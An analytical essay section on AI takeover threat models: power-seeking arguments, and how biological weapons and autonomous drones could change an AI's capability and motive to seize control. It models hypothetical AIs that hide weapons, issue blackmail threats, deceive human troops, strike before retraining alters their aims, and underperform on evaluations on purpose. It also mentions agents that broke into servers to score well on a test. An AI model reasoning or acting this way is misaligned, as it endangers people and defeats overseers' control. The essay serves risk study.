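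Instrumental convergence is the theory that some things, including power, are useful for so many goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theory combines claims of very different strength. He grants that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but says this doesn't mean the agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for existential risk needs the even stronger claim that the agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which doesn't follow either.

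Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They show that, for any assignment of rewards to states, most ways of shuffling those rewards among the states leave the agent at least as well off if it keeps more states within reach. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. They conjecture from this that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

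Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown is very different from wanting to disempower humanity, and the theorem doesn't show that one leads to the other. Second, the result depends on how the states are defined. If designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, the same theorem would show that most agents tend to go there. So either the danger is easy to remedy or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Third, we can learn little about an agent that learned its values by shuffling rewards among states. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference merely by luck, and giving him more crimes to choose from wouldn't make him more likely to commit one against her.

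These are good reasons not to infer an AI's ambition from a count of possible goals. They don't show that the ambition is small, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion. He thinks that to be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment (a very low *I* in the formula) or so much about something else that it outweighed everything (a very high *A*). Flawed training might produce either one, but Thorstad finds that the known examples of badly learned goals fall far short of this, and that many come from very simple systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 were far from simple, but they did it to score well on a test, which is much less ambitious than trying to rule the world.

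Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited version of the theory. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results. He proves that, under some precise versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer more power to less, but also that no such measure can rank every pair of situations. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes. We can't always predict what an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is.

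The difficulty mostly disappears when absolute power, or something close to it, is within reach. According to Tarsney, nearly any goal would then favour taking it, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or the attempt would require very large sacrifices. The theory predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power. A weapon would therefore strengthen the case for worry to the extent that it brought near-total control within reach, and the ability to destroy things is only a small part of that. The most important calculation here is how often such an agent would seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would leave it much worse off, which Tarsney leaves for future work.

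### Why not trade instead?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts for a different reason that AIs would attempt a violent takeover. In comments on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, he argued that even an AI that doesn't share human values could do better by lawful means. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy what it wanted, such as an enormous number of paperclips. War would be wasteful by comparison, since everyone whose plans the AI threatened, including other AIs, would fight back. If the AI lost, it could expect to be shut down. Barnett added that if powerful agents with different values generally had reason to conquer one another, history would contain far more attempts.

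Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, interpreted the argument as a claim about satisfaction in Carlsmith's framework. Under the formula, if lawful prospects raised *S* from 10 to 200, the threshold at even odds would be 460, almost as high as the 480 that the AI needed at a one-in-ten chance of success when its prospects were poor. Good enough terms could therefore nearly cancel the weapon's effect, but they would have to be very good, because better odds also make satisfaction a weaker deterrent. Each extra point of *S* raises the threshold by ten when the chance of success is one in ten, but by only two when it is even.

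Barnett also argues that even if sufficiently powerful AIs could take over easily, it might not be worth doing, because that depends on how much more they would gain from takeover than from compromise. A weapon that let an AI wage war with almost no effort or losses would not settle that comparison.

Erich Grunewald replied with the example of the Neanderthals, who died out largely because of modern humans even though violence had drawbacks then too. Barnett agreed that a less capable population sometimes disappears this way, but said this is not the usual outcome. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that Barnett's argument does little to reassure people who also fear a peaceful takeover, a prospect that worries Barnett much less. The argument still counts against the claim about weapons, because an AI that can gain power peacefully has less use for them.

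The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about what the AI can expect from good behaviour. At present AIs own nothing, and their developers can retrain or retire them at will. An AI whose aims conflict with its developers' might expect to achieve almost none of its aims by cooperating. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought suggest that giving AI systems more freedom to pursue their goals openly could reduce their incentive to seize power. They also warn that this freedom could make a coordinated takeover easier, since the AIs would start from a stronger position.

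Wars happen even though fighting destroys value, which means there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer. A standard explanation from the study of war is that the sides can miss this settlement because they misjudge each other's strength or because neither can trust the other to keep its word. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that both problems are especially likely between AIs and people, partly because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure and its workings hard to interpret.

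A new weapon can make the problem of trust worse and lead to a war that neither side wants. Suppose that people and an AI are in dispute over resources worth 100, that each would have a 50% chance of winning a war, and that each would lose 10 by fighting. Each then expects 40 from a war, so both would prefer to split the resources evenly. Now suppose that the AI will soon have a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. It could then expect 80 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave people with 20 at most. If people foresee this, they do better to fight now, while they can still expect 40, unless the AI can bind itself not to exploit the weapon. The AI therefore has a reason to hide the weapon or attack first.

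### Threats instead of conquest

An AI could benefit from some weapons without using them. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2023), lists the threat of mutual destruction with biological weapons among the ways an AI might take over. A successful threat would avoid several of the drawbacks above. It would leave the world intact, so what the AI gained would keep its value, and an AI that would never kill might still be willing to threaten. In the example, the AI would face the threshold of 80 rather than 560.

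Blackmail works only if people believe the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that engineered biological weapons could become powerful tools of blackmail, but only for groups "unhinged enough to credibly threaten to use them". A group that values many human lives, including those of its own members, can't credibly threaten to destroy them, so the advantage would go to reckless or callous groups.

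A reluctance to kill can make threatening an attack more attractive to an AI than carrying one out, but it also makes the threat less believable. If people knew that an AI strongly disliked killing, they could refuse its demands. An AI that cared about neither human lives nor its own survival would be easier to believe, but it would also have had little objection to simply using the weapon. Threats from an AI that needs people to run its power stations would be less believable too, because it would be threatening to destroy something it depends on. But people may not know which sort of AI they are dealing with, and some might give in rather than find out.

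Technology could offer a way around this. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI might let people or countries make commitments they can't go back on, such as a promise to retaliate even when retaliation would hurt them too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists threats and extortion among the dangers of giving AI agents this ability, which would usually be meant to help them cooperate. It also notes that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over more control to AI.

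An irrevocable threat would be a gamble for the AI, because it would have to carry the threat out if people refused. The AI that dislikes making a threat by 20 and carrying it out by 500 would then bear the 500 as well as the ordinary loss from failure. With an even chance that people give in, it would need an ambition of 580, slightly more than it would need to use the weapon outright at the same odds. With a nine in ten chance, it would need about 91. An irrevocable threat would therefore tempt an AI with strong inhibitions only if it was very confident of success.

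That confidence would depend partly on the demand. People are more likely to comply when an AI asks them to leave it alone than when it asks them to hand over their governments, so a weapon might protect an AI from shutdown long before it could give the AI control of anything. People also need some reason to think that giving in will make them safer and that another demand won't follow at once. Shulman suggested in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that we should assume an AI would bargain at least as well as an effective human politician. This seems reasonable for very capable systems, but it would also apply to any AIs advising the other side.

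### Less time to wait

Many AIs may care mainly about the near future, because most of the work people want from them is short. In Carlsmith's example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but may not have time to hack into them. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan over unlimited periods, although some tasks, such as managing a pension, require planning several years ahead.

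A weapon that made a takeover faster could give more AIs enough motive to attempt one. Suppose an AI values any result half as much for each year it has to wait. If it would value immediate control at 400, it would value control at 200 after a one-year takeover and at 50 after a three-year one. With a 50% chance of success, those attempts are worth 100 and 25 to the AI, so if it needs at least 80 to act, it would attempt only the faster one. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the more general point that impatient AIs mostly care less about taking over, especially if much of the value is gone by the time they succeed.

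The relevant period also includes the time the AI needs after victory to put its new power to use. A weapon that defeated people in a month but left the AI with ten years of rebuilding would lengthen the wait, so an impatient AI would have less reason to use it.

### Acting early

An AI could cooperate until a takeover was almost certain to succeed, but by waiting it would risk losing the chance to act. Its developers could retrain it, which might change its aims, or replace it with a newer model. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance next year, but has only a 10% chance of still being able to act by then. Waiting gives it a 5% chance overall, so if it cared only about success, it would do better to act now. It would have less reason to hurry if retraining would change its aims only slightly, because its successor would still want much the same things.

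Weapons can add to this pressure because the advantage they give may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a leading state that expects its rivals to build effective missile defences may feel it has to strike while it still can. An AI would be in a similar position if its weapon would stop working once people had prepared for it.

Rivalry between AIs could further reduce the motive each one needs, because it gives them a reason to move early even at poor odds. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many different groups develop AIs that are misaligned but not yet very capable, and many of these AIs rebel because they fear stronger rivals. Some may be trying only to gain enough independence to resist the others, rather than to rule the world. None succeeds, but several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

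In the formula, desperation is a fall in *S*. Suppose that a rival's victory would be as bad for an AI as its own defeat, and that the rival will certainly win if the AI does nothing. The AI's satisfaction is then −40, and the threshold becomes *I* − 40, or −20, whatever the chance of success. The AI has nothing to lose, so it will act even at odds of one in a thousand if it would rather win than be defeated, even after counting its dislike of the means. A rival's weapon could make the AI desperate in this way, but once it is desperate, a better weapon of its own would hardly affect its decision to act and would mainly affect how many people were harmed.

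People could also unintentionally reduce the motive an AI needs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If people trust it, the AI cooperates as long as fighting offers it no net gain. The more it expects people to shut it down, the more attractive fighting becomes. And if people suspect that it will turn hostile, their best choice is to shut it down. An AI with a dangerous weapon would give them good reason to suspect it, whatever it intended.

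This reasoning assumes that AIs compare their options carefully and find none better than rebellion. An AI with little chance of winning might instead try to negotiate, or keep cooperating in the hope that its successors would share some of its aims. If some AIs did rebel early and fail, people would at least have a warning. Sotala is not sure they could use the warning, because a catastrophe could disrupt institutions and long-term planning so badly that the next AI to escape control would do even more damage.

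## Biological weapons

Most weapons harm only the people they reach directly, so subduing a whole country with them takes an army or a very large arsenal. An infectious agent can spread from person to person, so an attacker using one would need neither. This kind of weapon would help an AI more than a better missile would, because an AI would start without soldiers or territory.

An AI also can't fall ill. People who release a contagious agent endanger themselves, their families and their allies, which has probably deterred some would-be attackers. An AI doesn't have that reason to hold back, although it may need the people who keep its data centre running.

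In the worked example above, a weapon made little difference to an AI that was unlikely to obtain it. Most of the public evidence on AI and biology is relevant to how likely an AI is to obtain a biological weapon, though researchers gathered nearly all of it to study human attackers.

### What AI models know

In 2025, the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam on solving practical problems in virology laboratories. They developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Experts with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their specialities, according to SecureBio's summary *AIs are expert-level at many virology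 skills*.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight biology tests, ten times each. The top score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled over that period. Those models are now out of date, but the result changed how people assess the risk. Companies had been able to argue that their models were safe partly because they did worse than experts, but METR (2026) points out that most biology tests no longer support that argument.

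A written test shows whether a model can pick the right answer to a question an expert has already written. In a laboratory, someone has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and then carry out the advice by hand.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what people without biological training could do with a model's help. They gave eight sets of written and computer-based problems to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and to 47 with a background in science or engineering. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

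The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. That limits the danger from amateur attackers, but it is much less reassuring about an AI takeover. An AI acting for itself wouldn't need to pass its knowledge to an amateur, so the models' own scores are more relevant to that risk.

### From plans to laboratory work

In a planning trial, participants write out how they would carry out a project, some with AI and some without, and experts grade the plans. This tests more than a written exam does, because participants must work out the steps and their order themselves. But a plan that looks workable can still fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out.

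Anthropic ran trials of this kind on acquiring biological weapons before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out uplift high enough to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable, and warn that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

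Laboratory trials come closest to testing what people can actually do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest so far, with 153 participants who had minimal laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. A randomly chosen half had access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone and without instruction on five tasks modelled on virology work. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

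Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group got further through the intermediate steps and had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

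Only nine people finished the trial, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices could do, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

The result still surprised people who had studied the question. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecast was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. METR, one of whose staff helped run the trial, says that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

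The models were knowledgeable but helped little, possibly because novices could not recognise a wrong answer or did not know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate job teaches more than reading about it. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But on the one task where they could check, Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier AI users did better, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped.

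The trial also provided a baseline success rate without AI, which had been a matter of major disagreement. An uplift figure is hard to interpret unless the baseline is known. If AI tripled an attacker's chance of success from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the attacker would still almost certainly fail.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also used employees with no laboratory experience. Neither study measured how much AI helps trained scientists with laboratory work. METR considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. The effect on trained scientists is probably more important for a takeover, because an AI looking for human helpers would have little reason to prefer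 beginners.

### The models of late 2026

The models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old. The main public evidence on newer models is the developers' own testing, and Anthropic's is the most detailed example discussed here. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above the first threshold and below the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put that model between the same two thresholds. The company found that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and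 that these limited its ability to stand in for scarce human experts.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is again below the second threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research scenarios and graders marked their reports. No team's report had so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet in the two scenarios he quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

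Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. This weakness is a bigger obstacle to a takeover than to misuse by a skilled team, because an expert using the model could correct some of those mistakes, while an AI working alone would have nobody to do so.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of the second threshold. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would cross it, which leaves the decision to judgement, and he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A misaligned model might also do badly in such an exercise on purpose, a possibility that developers can ignore if they fear only human attackers.

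In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder noted in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company had described five cases and had acted voluntarily. She argues that the lack of a law requiring it to act is a serious gap. The cases don't establish that anyone intended to make a weapon. Anthropic observes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dangerous work can look just like ordinary research, and that some of it has led to medicines.

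### Who would do the physical work?

An AI would need people or machines to do the physical work. If it relied on novices, it would run into much the same trouble as the models in the laboratory trial. It might do somewhat better, because the novices in that trial decided what to ask, while an AI in charge of a project could ask for whatever information it needed. Skilled helpers would be more useful, but also more likely to recognise what they were working on and report it.

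GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* mentions early cases in which AI directed the design of experiments and people carried them out. It says laboratories may eventually automate the physical work, so that models could learn directly from the results. The need for skilled lab workers would then offer less protection against both human attackers and AIs. Some protection would remain, because a robotic laboratory still has owners who can check what it is making, needs supplies and repairs, and may buy synthetic DNA from firms that screen orders.

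Past weapons programmes give another reason for doubt. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack in the 1990s caused no known deaths. Its best-known killings involved a chemical weapon. The Soviet programme went much further, but it employed a huge workforce for decades.

The relevance of this history to an AI depends on why the programmes struggled. Secrecy tends to cut scientists off from colleagues who could help them, and organisations lose knowledge when experienced people leave. An AI could suffer less from both problems, since it could run many copies of itself that share what they know. But living things often behave unpredictably, and an AI would need the same slow trial and error as anyone else. Few groups have seriously tried, so their failures are also weak evidence about an attacker with different strengths.

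An AI might be able to use an existing state weapons programme instead of building its own. The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment judges that several states probably still have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If one of these programmes came to depend on an AI, the AI would already have laboratories and trained staff to work with, but it would still have to get them to serve its own purposes without anyone noticing.

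The last major doubt about biological weapons is that nobody can call back a contagious agent once it is spreading. This is a serious defect for an army, because the disease could reach its own soldiers and civilians. It is among the best explanations for why states have held back, but of the major doubts it carries over least reliably from people to AIs. The defect matters much less to an AI that doesn't care what happens to people, though an AI that did care, or that still needed human workers, would have reason to avoid a weapon it couldn't control.

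### Worse before better

The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI would increase the danger of engineered pandemics before reducing it. It is responding to the argument that we should build superintelligent AI quickly because it could protect us from such pandemics.

The essay assumes that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI speeds up science in general, and according to the essay, there is no apparent way to advance biology without people also learning the dangerous parts. If AI packed a century of progress into ten years, a malicious scientist could have the necessary knowledge by 2036, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. Governments would also have far less time to prepare.

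On this view, AI could eliminate the risk only by becoming powerful enough to control what everyone does with biology. The best way to limit the danger would be to keep the period before that as short as possible. But this would leave little time to make sure the AI had the right aims.

The offence-defence balance seems to affect the risk from biological weapons, because whether a pathogen could kill everyone depends partly on how well people can detect, avoid and treat it. The essay seems right that knowledge that doesn't exist today will exist later whichever side is favoured, but wrong to conclude that the balance therefore doesn't matter here.

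One commenter objected that the essay assumes AI will accelerate biological research but not the means of managing it. Another offered cybersecurity as a counterexample, because developers who get a powerful model slightly before attackers do can use it to find and fix flaws in their software first. A third expects defenders to win in cybersecurity but wasn't confident that they will in biology. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, whereas vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to reach people.

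One commenter also disputed the premise about present knowledge, guessing that states had been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but hadn't done so because none of them wanted to. Someone else added that a state would have no use for a weapon it couldn't protect its own population from. If that is what has kept us safe, an AI is worrying in the same way as an apocalyptic sect, because either may not share a state's interest in surviving.

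Another reply was that "accelerate AI or not" is too crude a choice, because developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence by choosing what data to gather and which uses to build for. The commenter thought this would gain a lot of time, but not an unlimited amount. Time matters to the claim about weapons because the capability threshold for takeover would be lowest after AI made such weapons feasible and before people had built defences against them.

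### Why Noah Smith became more worried

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith explained why he had become much more worried about AI. In 2023, he had argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would not destroy humanity. He reasoned that they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach them how.

He had overlooked that computer code is also a language. Models had learned to write software and use it to carry out long tasks, so they could act on the world without persuading anyone. He also noticed that people readily stopped checking the work once the software was good enough. He expects competition to push humans out of any process that runs faster without them, including biological research, and he doubts that every laboratory will insist on keeping people involved.

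He worries most about a pandemic because, as Covid showed, people are very vulnerable to new viruses, and killing them that way would be far easier than hunting them down with machines. He worries less about robots because an AI would have to control everything from mines to chip factories to do without humanity, and robotics is still too rudimentary for that. He also thinks an AI capable of running all this would probably see peaceful coexistence as a better option. He considered whether AI could shut down the software farming depends on, but expects that people could call on a rival company's AI to fix it.

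Smith says he is not an expert in biology. Part of his evidence is the o3 result on the virology test, which the laboratory trial has since shown to be a poor guide to what novices can do. He put his worry to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to its reply, automation doesn't remove the biological constraints, and new viruses still need experimental testing. The reply also described a catastrophe as unlikely but not negligible, and extinction as less likely still. Some of his readers were more concerned about the people who control AI. One feared that whoever ran the most advanced systems could use them to set up a lasting dictatorship.

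The scenario that worries Smith begins with a human terrorist, so it is a case of misuse rather than takeover. But the laboratory automation behind it would matter for both. Automating a laboratory is much easier than automating an entire economy, so AIs could become able to make biological weapons years before they could manage without people.

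## Autonomous weapons and automated armed forces

A pathogen can kill people, but an army can also guard a power station, arrest a minister or disperse a crowd. So far, armies have needed large numbers of people to do these things. If machines took over most of this work, an AI that controlled the machines would have a force it could direct and call back.

### Four kinds of military system

The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament. Weapons that meet or nearly meet this definition vary greatly in how useful they would be to an AI trying to take over.

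The oldest autonomous weapons are defensive. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* says about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and much of the software is fairly simple. For example, if more missiles are approaching a warship than its crew can handle, an operator can switch on a program that lets the ship's Phalanx gun pick out and shoot at them by itself. An AI that seized such a gun could do little with it beyond the area around that one ship.

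With guided munitions, a person chooses the target and the missile finds its own way there. The Pentagon calls these semi-autonomous, but the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurred. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that a semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "discrete group of potential targets". In theory, this could include a drone whose software recognises a particular formation of tanks. Guided munitions would add little to an AI's power unless it also controlled the people or systems that launch them.

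Drones that choose their own targets matter more for a takeover, because they can do some of the work of soldiers with no soldiers present. AI in command probably matters most. A system that plans operations, recommends targets or passes on orders could direct crewed forces as well as automated ones as long as people trusted it, even though it isn't a weapon under the US definition.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, instead sorts the weapons by target in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He separates weapons that attack people from those that attack crewed vehicles and bases and those that attack other autonomous weapons, and he worries most about the first group. He leaves out AI used for strategy because he considers it only an aid to human decisions.

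Military AI that starts out assisting people can end up in control. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for people to control and machines make the decisions. An army could pass that point without anyone choosing to put an AI in charge.

### Soldiers can refuse

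Nobody can seize or rule a country alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can desert or overthrow them. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup soon collapsed. But refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army crushed the protests without him.

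An automated force would remove this check if it obeyed whoever controlled its software. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a dictator who builds a completely loyal army and police force out of drones and robots. Amodei similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. His main fear about military AI is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

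These warnings are mostly about people seizing power, but the loss of human soldiers would help an AI even more than it would help a general. A general can appeal to his troops' loyalty, beliefs or hopes of promotion, whereas few soldiers would volunteer if an AI openly asked them to help it overthrow humanity. The AI would have to deceive human troops, but it could command automated ones just by controlling their software. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention several ways to gain that control, including political subversion, hidden instructions planted by insiders, and hacking, though an AI that already ran the force wouldn't need any of them.

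Automation also replaces many separate decisions about whether to obey with one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs five units to obey and that each unit's human commander has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all five obey is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose that copies of a single AI model run all five units, and that the model has a 90% chance of refusing. If the copies all decide alike, the chance that all five obey is 10%, about three times as high as with the human commanders, even though each unit is much less likely to obey.

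Real commanders aren't independent either, because they watch one another and one refusal can encourage more. The numbers therefore overstate the contrast. But the danger is greater if the model itself is trying to seize power, because its willingness to refuse human orders would then be no protection. Every unit would also share any flaw in its aims.

Aguirre sees a dilemma in whether to build weapons that can refuse illegal orders. Such weapons might also disobey when they shouldn't, leaving people with intelligent weapons they couldn't control. But weapons that can't disobey would remove an existing barrier to atrocities. Either design could help an AI take over. Fully obedient weapons would serve an AI that had gained the power to give orders, while weapons that can disobey could themselves be misaligned.

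### Drone swarms

Aguirre argues that small drones designed to kill people could be weapons of mass destruction. One person could use a swarm to kill many people with very little support, whereas deaths from guns, tanks and aircraft rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. He suggests mass production might lower the price to $100 a drone. If half of them worked and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million.

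MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. They add that building and operating a swarm currently costs much less than protecting against one. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI, with an even more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. He thinks such a force could be an "unbeatable army", able to defeat any other military and to suppress dissent by following every citizen around.

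The hangar calculation shows that such drones would take up little room, but not that anyone could manufacture eight billion of them, get them to where people are or keep them powered. Amodei's army scenario assumes his "country of geniuses", so it provides little evidence about what a weaker AI could do.

In the comments on Aguirre's post, one sceptic raised practical objections. The $100 drones of the time could fly only about 100 metres. Consumer models with a range of one to eight kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a drone that also had to carry a weapon and a computer couldn't be designed purely for range. Most people are indoors at any given time, the alarm would spread quickly, and the drones would probably run out of energy within minutes, ending the attack. Making hundreds of thousands of them would be a large industrial project, which the sceptic thought only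 a state could manage. The sceptic also noted that the Future of Life Institute had released a film about such weapons three years earlier, and that nobody seemed to be developing them publicly.

Aguirre replied that these objections assumed little progress in attack and much effort on defence. He cited Turkey's Kargu drones as evidence that lethal autonomous weapons were fairly easy to develop, and he thought small states were a far greater danger than terrorists. The sceptic answered that if we imagine better attacking drones, we should imagine better defending ones too. Amodei answers that only a side with comparably powerful AI could match the quality or quantity of an AI-designed swarm. In a war against a misaligned AI, people would therefore need other AIs that were about as capable and still on their side.

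The sceptic's argument is strong if an AI has to build its own swarm in secret, since it would start with no factories and no territory. The argument is much weaker if a state builds the drones and then puts an AI in charge of them. Mass-producing drones is also less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020, now that Russia and Ukraine both make them in very large numbers.

Drones could also lower the motivation threshold, which biological weapons might not. Aguirre notes that drones would leave territory relatively undamaged and could distinguish between targets, which he thinks makes people more likely to use them. An AI that won with drones would control a world with working factories and power stations. It might also be less reluctant to use them if it could win by killing relatively few people. In the earlier formula, an AI whose dislike of the means was 500 needed an ambition of 560 at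 even odds. If a more selective weapon reduced that dislike to 100, the AI would need an ambition of only 160.

Drones would make an AI's threats more believable because it could carry out a limited attack, pause and repeat its demand. It couldn't limit or pause a pandemic in the same way.

### What armies were using by late 2026

Russia and Ukraine both use drones with some autonomy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that their forces had deployed drones that use onboard cameras and image-recognition software to lock onto targets, according to *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026).

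Sources disagree about whether any of these weapons is fully autonomous. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) counts Russia's widely used Lancet as a lethal autonomous weapon, because it reportedly identifies targets independently before crashing into them. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* agrees that weapons in Ukraine can spot and pursue targets by themselves, but says that none is fully autonomous yet. Amodei took the same view of drone warfare in January 2026. Much of this disagreement is about how much a weapon must do by itself to count as autonomous. For example, if a pilot flies a drone to the battlefield and the drone then picks out a tank and attacks it, the drone is autonomous for only the last part of its flight.

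The large powers are preparing to go further. Transformer reports that the US Replicator programme is developing autonomous drones to help defend Taiwan against a possible Chinese attack, and that China is training autonomous drones and robots of its own. Smaller groups are also trying. According to Lee, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that developers based in Russia had used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could coordinate with one another. Before Anthropic banned their accounts, they had loaded the software onto real hardware for simulations, though that is still far from having a swarm that works in battle.

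Militaries also use AI in planning and targeting. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes an "AI-first" approach to warfare that the US military is introducing in operations from Iran to Venezuela. The military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict but says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

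The value of those decisions depends on the conditions in which people make them. US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but it does require them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Transformer explains. Britain also requires appropriate human oversight, Lee reports. Such wording doesn't specify how much time and information the person must have. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, nearly all of them sound, could easily stop checking them.

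### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

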